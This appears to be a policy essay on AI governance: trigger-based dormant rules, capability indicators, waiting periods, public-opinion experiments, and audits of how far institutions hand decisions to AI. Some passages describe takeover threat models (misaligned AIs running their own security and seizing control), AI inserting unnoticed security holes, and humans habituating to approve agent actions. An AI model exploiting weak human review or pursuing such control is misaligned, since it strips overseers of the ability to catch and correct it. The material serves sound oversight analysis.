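Rules on how a restriction lapses get less attention than the other rules, but they can undo them. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also lets one careless company release the others from their commitments. An expiry date protects against a law outliving the technology it was written for, but it adds a date to a rule that was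 meant to avoid one.

### Matching triggers to policies

Sarma and colleagues, in their report for RAND, recommend different kinds of trigger for different policies.

| Policy area | What should start it |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability |
| Support for workers | Observed job losses, wage changes or productivity shifts |
| Research, infrastructure and training of specialists | Nothing: fund them continuously |

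For security, the trigger has to come before a company releases its model, so evaluators need access to unreleased systems. A test result alone may also mislead, because a new hacking ability may not make attacks more likely if potential victims can defend themselves well. Sarma and colleagues want officials to consider such practical barriers too.

Economic triggers work well if disruption takes years. A legislature could pass more generous unemployment insurance now and have it start automatically when job losses in several occupations reach a set level. But if AI suddenly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. The trigger would then need to start direct income support instead of retraining.

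### Where RAND's two example triggers stand

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revise any plan based on long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. As of December 2026, neither has clearly happened, but both are close enough that whether they have happened depends on how one measures them.

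The obvious indicator for the first is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, few of which were very long.

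The horizon had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that continued from February to December, the 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 68 hours, slightly less than two 40-hour working weeks. The interval would have run from 30 hours to 373, or from less than one working week to more than nine.

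The required success rate matters as much. In April, the best models could complete tasks of only about 3 hours with an 80% success rate. At the same rate of doubling, they would reach about 12 hours by December. A legislature that wrote "80%" instead of "50%" into its rule would delay the trigger by roughly ten months, perhaps without realizing it.

The trend is less regular than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI is still improving exponentially on work that a computer can check, but it is weaker on work that needs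 judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Hong (2026) reports in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the group tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A rule triggered by AI performance on checkable software projects alone may therefore take effect very soon, while one triggered by performance on general professional work may not.

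The nearest published figure for the second trigger is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. This is about half the 50% that Sarma and colleagues specify, but the share had been rising very fast and the estimate is more than three months old. In September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

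Measuring how much AI speeds up research can give a different result from measuring its share of the work. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was also about twofold. By the same calculation, a 26% share would give a speed-up of only about 1.35. The two measures don't have to match, because AI also helps people with work they still lead. But a rule based on a twofold speed-up might already apply to Anthropic, while one based on a 50% share might not.

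Better measurements are possible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole. But a public laboratory could repeat it with each new model without relying on a company's internal records, a considerable advantage given the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

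### Why passing a threshold often changes nothing

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically start a response. AI has already passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, and gained users extremely fast. None of these events changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning once AI passes them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. They would use indicators to organise regular assessments without committing to a particular response.

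This history is good evidence that milestones don't produce policy by themselves. It is weaker evidence about legal triggers, because no law required anyone to act when AI passed a bar exam. A more serious objection is that thresholds are hard to choose. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether AI has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one.

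In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (April 2026) takes the opposite view from RAND on automatic responses. Xavier proposes a form of adaptive planning in which ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI would decide in advance which capabilities, incidents or signs of misuse should lead to tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. These controls would then start automatically. Officials would also review the whole arrangement, including any near misses, every three or six months. Xavier wants the plan to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but has not tested it in practice.

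Automatic controls are easier to justify for a court's own software than for a national industry, since a court can easily switch a tool off and on again. For an expensive restriction, a legislature could combine an automatic trigger with ministerial discretion. The trigger would start a one-month review, after which the restriction would take effect unless a named minister published reasons for holding it back. Officials could still stop a false alarm, but they would have to do so publicly.

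### How much time a dormant rule saves

Whether a rule takes effect in time depends on a subtraction:

margin = time from trigger to harm − time from trigger to working rule

Suppose serious harm can follow nine months after the trigger, and a new law takes 18 months to pass.

| Approach | Trigger to working rule | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start drafting after the trigger | 18 months | 9 months late |
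| Use a dormant power that starts in one month | 1 month | 8 months early |
| The same power, with the indicator checked every six months | Up to 7 months | At least 2 months early |
| The same power, with the indicator checked once a year | Up to 13 months | Up to 4 months late |

The dormant power takes effect 17 months sooner because the legislature has already authorized it. Infrequent measurement can cancel most of that gain, which is why Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

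Eighteen months is optimistic for a large law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. If legislators had started only after a trigger that came nine months before the rules were needed, the rules would have been three and a half years late. The original proposal also had no dedicated rules for such models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and legislators had to add some.

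Most of the Act's remaining rules were due to start in August 2026, five years and three months after the Act was proposed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, because the technical standards were not ready. Many of these rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027. A December 2027 start would make the lead time more than six and a half years. The postponement plan is a useful model for other event-based rules because its final date prevents a slow committee from delaying the law indefinitely.

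### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, contains the most prominent current proposal for an event-based rule. It outlines American legislation for the most advanced AI. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

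Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would start when the model is finished, so the rule works the same way whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. It would also end automatically, which makes it less disruptive than a pause with no fixed end.

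Amodei applies the wait only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that even if the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

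With four extra months, the dormant power whose indicator officials check once a year would take effect just in time, but a law that legislators start drafting after the trigger would still be too late. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure. That gap is a good argument for a law that binds competitors too.

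David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to keep out smaller rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. It also reports safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

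The objection partly applies to compulsory audits and risk assessments, which cost a start-up proportionally more than Anthropic. It applies much less to the waiting period, which mainly slows whichever companies are in the lead. Congress could also set duties by company size, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei's other positions don't fit the accusation well either, since a company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from being sued.

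Sacks has a better case against fixed thresholds for computing power. In October, a draft bill attributed to Anthropic classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's warning that this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold does cover more companies every year. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risk, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

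Lifland would still rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold. Computing power is easier to count, and Lifland expects any government decision to block a model to involve disputed judgements about risk. But Lifland thinks the government should be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

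Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Congress had passed no new law. The companies had signed only a voluntary agreement at the White House.

### When the date matters again

A dormant power is useless if nobody is able to use it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues suggest finding such gaps in advance through capability-based planning, which defence ministries already use. Planners list what a government must be able to do in many different crises, instead of following the usual approach of preparing for the most likely one. Britain's experience shows the danger of the usual approach. An influenza pandemic topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19 that people without symptoms can spread.

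The method has three steps. First, planners write a varied set of AI crisis scenarios, for example one in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. For each of four kinds of threat (loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks), they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis intentionally, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Next, they rate each possible government action by whether it applies, whether the government could take it in time without special preparation, whether anything could replace it, how well it works and what side effects it has. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring actions that help in many scenarios without backfiring.

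In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government actions and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, the government could not act in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could handle some of the work in biological and cyber crises, but they were less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 actions, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priority rules. But when the researchers counted only actions that would decisively stop a crisis, containing AI systems already in use ranked first.

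These results are preliminary, because the research team rated the actions itself and rated each one at most twice. But the finding about preparation fits the earlier example of the inspectors, who need two years of hiring and training. Whenever AI arrives, if the government waits for the trigger before it hires them, they will be ready 15 months after the harm, even if the legislature granted the necessary power long before.

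The government therefore has to decide whether to pay for inspectors before the trigger, and that decision depends on the date. Suppose it starts drafting the law in January 2027, the law takes 18 months to pass, and hiring begins then. The inspectors would be ready in mid-2030. If the probability within each window is spread evenly, the pooled forecast gives a 27% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. Early would put it at 52% and Late at 6%. If the government instead starts hiring under existing powers while the legislature debates, the inspectors would be ready at the start of 2029, and the pooled chance of being too late falls to 17%.

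Late might reasonably think the earlier start isn't worth the money, while Early would probably want to borrow experts from elsewhere as well. The two can agree on the text of the law but disagree about its budget. They should find it easiest to agree on expanding the laboratory that tests AI models, because that is useful on any timeline and no trigger will work without someone to measure whether it has been met.

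## Presenting an uncertain date to the public and to legislators

A rule that takes effect only after a trigger still needs a majority to pass it now, as does the budget for a testing laboratory. Brundage came to believe that most policymakers won't act unless the situation seems urgent. Naming a near date, an obvious way to make it seem urgent, hardly worked in the most direct test so far.

### An experiment with three dates

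In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the arrival date of this "transformative AI" as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group received no date.

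All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also said whether they supported several policies, including job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

People who read an earlier date were generally no more worried about losing their jobs than those who read a later one, and no more supportive of any of these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Reading any date at all raised concern about unemployment modestly but left policy views unchanged. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss, by the account in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. (The same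 account also has shorter timelines making people "slightly more anxious", which is hard to reconcile with the rest.)

The experiment was too small to detect a slight effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The result is good evidence that changing the year doesn't have a large effect on support for a policy, but it can't rule out a shift of three or four points, which might matter in a close vote.

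It fits earlier work. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three experiments by Zhang in which warnings about workplace automation did not raise support for policies that would prepare workers.

One possible explanation is that participants already expected a near date. In 2023 the median American forecast was that artificial general intelligence was only two years away, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). Someone with that view would have learned almost nothing from reading in March 2024 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026. If so, the experiment might have different results in other countries. When Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden, only 28.4% expected AGI at all.

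The participants read one text from unnamed experts and answered straight away, which also differs from how people usually form political opinions. Menon and Zhang did not test whether participants believed the experts, and they could not follow anyone's views over time. Their result provides little evidence about what would happen if a trusted politician repeated a date for a year, or if a neighbour lost a job to AI.

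American opinion has probably moved since then. YouGov found in May 2026 that most Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, and that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People this worried may respond differently to a date, or they may learn even less from one.

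People seem to respond more to information about their own jobs than to a date. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the levels of taxes and government handouts they preferred. A labour ministry that wants support for retraining would probably do better to tell paralegals what is happening to their occupation than to announce a year for transformative AI.

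### What moved opinion in three countries

A larger experiment varied what people heard about AI's effects but gave no date for them. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, after publicly registering their study plans. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing.

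The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject.

| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
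|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

A politician's account of what AI will do can change how many people want the government to act. But the effects in Menon and Zhang's experiment are small, and most are within the margin of error. Each statement also recommended policies as well as making a prediction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction.

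The balanced statement, which is the closest to an honest forecast, made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to act themselves. A minister who admits to being unsure can therefore still win support for acting, but a campaigner who does so may collect fewer signatures.

All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, so wanting the government to act didn't lead people to any particular policy. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition.

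The effects on policy views also faded. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. The second survey was smaller, but it should still have been large enough to detect the original nine-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if that gap had lasted. Between the surveys, Donald Trump was elected and the German government collapsed, so people had other things to think about. A government can't rely on one alarming speech to maintain public support for a law that takes two years to pass.

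### Similar forecasts, different policies

If timelines determined people's priorities, those with similar forecasts would tend to want similar policies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. The study, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago with university economists, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

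Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They also forecast economic growth and said whether they supported each of six policies. The table groups the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts", as Karger and colleagues mostly do.

| | Chance of rapid progress (middle half of answers) | Median growth forecast for 2025–2029 | Support retraining | Support basic income | Support job guarantee |
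|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7–20% | 2.5% a year | 72% | 37% | 14% |
| AI experts | 5–20% | 2.5% | 69% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 5–15% | 2.5% | 76% | 39% | 29% |
| Public | 5–25% | 2.4% | 79% | 48% | 57% |

The public and economists make very similar forecasts, but the public is about four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Even expectations about a policy's effects poorly predict who supports it. Economists expected a job guarantee to increase the share of adults in the labour force by one percentage point and a basic income to reduce it by two, yet they were nearly three times as likely to support the basic income as the job guarantee.

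Groups' policy views, then, don't follow their forecasts. Individuals might still change their policy views if their forecasts changed. Karger and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked about support in general rather than under each scenario, but some participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. The public sample is also unusual, since the survey took eight hours on average.

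Karger and colleagues also divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Most came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy accounted for about 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI would improve for only 0.3%. Some of that 16% may arise because economists imagined the same scenario differently, since each scenario combined skills as different as writing books and washing dishes. But the gap is so large that an adviser who spends a meeting with economists defending a date is probably not addressing their main disagreement.

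### Congress in September 2026

The most prominent warnings to legislators so far came in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies backed Amodei's call to slow development. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the companies' sudden agreement hid the lack of agreement in Congress.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that AI companies could "self-police". President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Several Republican senators said after a policy lunch on 15 September that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

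Others wanted to act but had different plans:

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a bill that would make large developers publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control.
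- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for powerful models, and a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns.

Senate negotiators were working on another bill, which OpenAI supported more strongly than its rivals did. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself. Ten days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) still reported little agreement on what to do.

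Hardly any of this disagreement was about when advanced AI will arrive. The table sorts the main disputes by whether a nearer date would probably change anyone's position.

| Dispute | Positions in September | Would a nearer date matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Trump: a "hoax"; Johnson: overstated | Possibly, for someone who dismisses the danger because it seems remote |
| Would slowing down help? | Johnson: a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China | It could make this objection stronger |
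| Whom can the public trust to check AI? | Senator Thom Tillis: the industry should go first; Senator Maria Cantwell: independent testers | Very little |
| Should federal law override state law? | Obernolte and Trahan: yes, for three years; some Democrats and safety advocates: no | Very little |

The last two are disputes about regulation and trust, and would look much the same if everyone accepted either Kokotajlo's timeline or Erdil's. Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but wanted the companies to write the first rules. Cantwell was worried enough to demand strong federal standards, and opposed overriding state laws if those standards turned out to be weak. Better forecasts wouldn't bring the two senators together, but an agreement on who tests the models might.

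The midterm elections seemed to be the deadline that mattered most. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote, citing the short session and other priorities. Even if an adviser had persuaded every senator that AGI would arrive in 2028, the Senate's calendar would still have been full.

Before arguing about a date, an adviser can ask a legislator what they would support if they knew transformative AI would arrive in 2029, and what they would support if they knew it would arrive in 2045. If the answers are the same, the date isn't the obstacle to agreement. If they differ, the adviser knows which forecast to present and which bill it bears on.

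### Three wordings of one forecast

When the date does matter, the wording affects what listeners prepare for. The pooled forecast from the three invented advisers can be worded in at least three ways.

| Form | Wording | What a listener may expect |
|---|---|---|
| Single year | "Transformative AI will arrive in about 2035." | Nothing urgent for several years, then one event |
| Range | "There is a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of 2029, a 30% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2036, and a 45% chance that it arrives later or never." | An open question, with some support for whatever the listener already thinks |
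| Scenario | "There is one chance in four that it arrives by the end of 2029. If it does, inspectors we start organising next month will be too late." | A specific failure that the listener can decide whether to prevent |

These expectations are plausible guesses, since Menon and Zhang tested only single years.

A single year is the easiest way of presenting the forecast to remember, but also the most misleading. The pooled forecast puts only about a 4% chance on 2035 itself, and naming only that year leaves out the chance that transformative AI arrives early. There is also a roughly even chance that 2035 will end without transformative AI, and many people would then conclude that the forecasters had been wrong.

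Ord warns about naming a year that then passes without incident. The risk is greater for campaigners who name an early year to get attention. If they used the pooled forecast to warn of transformative AI "by 2029", there would be a 75% chance that it would not arrive by then. Their next warning would be harder to believe, even if it had better evidence behind it. In Menon and Zhang's study, one group read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, and the year is ending without large effects on employment. Despite AI's rapid progress, anyone who remembers that text could reasonably think the experts had raised a false alarm.

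A range avoids this but is easy to shorten carelessly. In spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, presents this result under a heading in which experts predict that AI "will be able to" do this by 2030. The heading leaves out the 50% but keeps the 80%, which someone who reads only the heading could easily mistake for the experts' confidence. If professional forecasters can drop the probability from a heading, newspapers are likely to drop it too. Putting the probability first in the sentence helps, because an editor is less likely to cut it there.

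Very wide ranges have a different weakness. A finance minister could use Ord's, from 3 years to 100, to justify any budget.

Scenarios make it easier to discuss what to do. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic's research institute, describe three scenarios for 2026 to 2030, with modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. A labour ministry can plan for either without choosing a date for AGI.

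A vivid scenario can sound like a prediction, so each one needs a probability. The title of *AI 2027* makes it sound like a forecast for that year, although some of its team later gave medians in the 2030s. Scenarios also need exact descriptions. Economists in the Chicago study expected growth of only 3.3% a year under "rapid" progress, less than a quarter of the growth in the "extreme" scenario. The rapid scenario describes what AI could do, while the extreme one describes work that AI would already be doing. A legislator who heard about both *AI 2027* and the Chicago study might think the two teams disagree much more than they do.

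A forecast can also alter what it predicts, for example by drawing investment, as Sarma and colleagues point out. If a government announced that AGI was likely by 2029, investors might put more money into chips and data centres, and AGI might arrive sooner. The announcement might also encourage a rival government to race. Or it might persuade legislators to slow development enough that AGI did not arrive by 2029.

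A forecaster can't remove this effect but can state the assumption behind the number, as Christiano does. A legislator who hears Christiano's figure without being told that it assumes nobody slows development might conclude that there is nothing left to decide.

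## Finding which decisions an institution has already handed to AI

Companies and public bodies are already letting AI make some of their decisions while legislators argue about when advanced AI will arrive. Handoff means letting AI make decisions that people or institutions used to make, or relying on AI that nobody could stop if it acted against them. It is easy to miss because the same official may still sign the letters after AI has started making the decisions. To find out how much it has handed over, an institution has to check each decision separately.

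### Trust, decisions and knowledge

Kokotajlo's March 2026 draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust handoff, people rely on AI not to seriously harm them, though it could if it chose to. In a decision handoff, AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a person formally approves them. Both can be small or large, and the large examples here come from the scenario *AI 2027*.

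| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Trust handoff | A programmer lets Claude write most of a program. Claude could insert security holes that the programmer would not notice. | Thousands of copies of one AI help to run their own company's network security and design their successor. If their goals are wrong, they could end up controlling the world. |
| Decision handoff | The programmer states a general goal and accepts whatever Claude suggests, unless two seconds are enough to see that it is absurd. | A superintelligent AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee could object, but has learned that its objections only waste time. |

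Kokotajlo compares decision handoff to a kingdom with a child king and a grand vizier, the minister who runs it. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes needs to understand the vizier and can mostly ignore the king.

In principle, AI could make every important decision while other AIs and human monitors watched it too closely for it to seize power. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine and expects the trust handoff to come first, possibly much earlier. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the trust handoff is the point of no return, yet politicians keep giving orders and the AI keeps obeying them for months afterwards.

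A commenter on the draft suggested a third kind, "epistemic handoff", in which people make the decisions but rely on AI for what they know. A president might decide everything personally from briefings that an AI wrote, but the AI would then determine which information the president saw.

Another commenter found the first two terms vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed their trust to the staff. People are also unlikely to make a decision that feels like handing over trust. The commenter worried that people would define handoff so broadly that it was bound to happen, then conclude that a dangerous form of it was bound to happen too. The commenter thought it would be better to measure how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and whether one AI holds the power or several compete for it.

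Kokotajlo liked the comparison with employees but was somewhat dissatisfied with the terms and asked for alternatives. The draft already describes both kinds as matters of degree, treated as yes-or-no only for convenience. Kokotajlo doesn't think the concepts are impossible to test, but agrees that they should be easier to measure. Keeping them separate is also useful because otherwise someone whose plan gives AI enormous power can deny that it involves any handoff by saying that humans will still make the important decisions.

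The objection is a good reason not to look for the day an office handed its decisions to AI. It matters less to an auditor, who can record how far each handoff has gone.

### An audit of one office

The auditor first lists the institution's decisions, then records who proposes an answer to each one, who can refuse it, how often people change the proposal, whether staff could do the work without AI, and how long it would take to return to working that way. Xavier recommends that public bodies keep similar information, including how easily an error could be reversed and who has the right to review or override the AI.

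The table shows part of an audit for an invented benefits office.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who can refuse | Proposals changed | Could staff do it unaided? | Time to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or refuse a claim | AI | Caseworker | 15 in 1,000 | Yes, but slowly | Weeks |
| Stop a payment on suspicion of fraud | AI | Senior officer | 120 in 1,000 | Yes | Days |
| Choose which claims to inspect | AI | Nobody | None | No, the people who did it have left | A year, to hire and train |
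| Change the rules on who qualifies | Policy staff, using AI summaries | Minister | About half | Yes | Months |

The institution has most clearly handed AI the choice of which claims to inspect. An auditor who looked only at decisions that need approval would have missed this. The minister is in charge of the rules, but a minister who reads only AI summaries may have handed over some of the knowledge behind those rules.

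Ordinary claims are harder to judge. Staff approve 985 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations, but three very different offices could report that figure, so it doesn't by itself show that staff are rubber-stamping them.

| | Wrong recommendations by the AI | Wrong ones that staff correct | Right ones that staff change | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office | 15 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
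| Overworked office | 60 | 15 | 0 | 25% |
| Inattentive office | 100 | 5 | 10 | 5% |

A manager can find out which kind of office it is by planting errors. Experienced officers first decide 40 claims from the original documents. The manager then attaches a wrong recommendation to each claim, puts it in the ordinary queue and makes sure no letter goes out. If caseworkers catch 36 of the 40 errors, they are reviewing the claims, but if they catch only five, they are mostly signing. Forty claims are enough to tell these results apart, since the 95% confidence intervals for the share of errors caught run from about 76% to 97% and from about 4% to 27%. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as the AI's real ones, or the test will overstate how well the staff catch errors.

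A second check shows whether the caseworkers or the AI are making the decisions. Caseworkers who normally change 15 of every 1,000 AI recommendations decide 200 new claims without seeing what the AI recommends. If they reach the same answer as the AI on 197 claims, or 98.5%, their usual approval rate is what independent judgement would produce. If they agree on only 170, or 85%, then on their own they would decide about 150 of every 1,000 claims differently from the AI. Because they normally change only 15, the AI's answer replaces theirs on roughly 135.

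The office has handed its decisions on those 135 claims to the AI, because anyone who wanted to predict them should study the AI and ignore the caseworkers, as with the vizier and the king. This isn't evidence that the office is making worse decisions, since the AI may be right about most of the claims.

Both checks should use the original documents. If the AI also writes the summary of each claim, a caseworker may feel free to disagree with the AI but have no way of knowing that the summary left out a payslip.

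To measure trust handoff, the office also has to ask how much harm the system could do before anyone noticed, if its goals were wrong or someone had tampered with it. If an AI wrongly refused one extra claim in 200 from a single district, the errors might go undetected for years.

### How carefully people check AI's proposals

In a controlled study, people approving an AI's actions caught few of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, a programming agent that asked their permission before running commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

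The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. The study is good evidence that people stop reading repetitive requests, but it had no group that reviewed commands from a human colleague, so it doesn't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a person. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was responding to weak human approval by handing approval to an automated check by default.

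In ordinary use, people accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A single approval rate for the whole product would hide this difference, so each type of decision is worth auditing separately.

Scrutiny can also change over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

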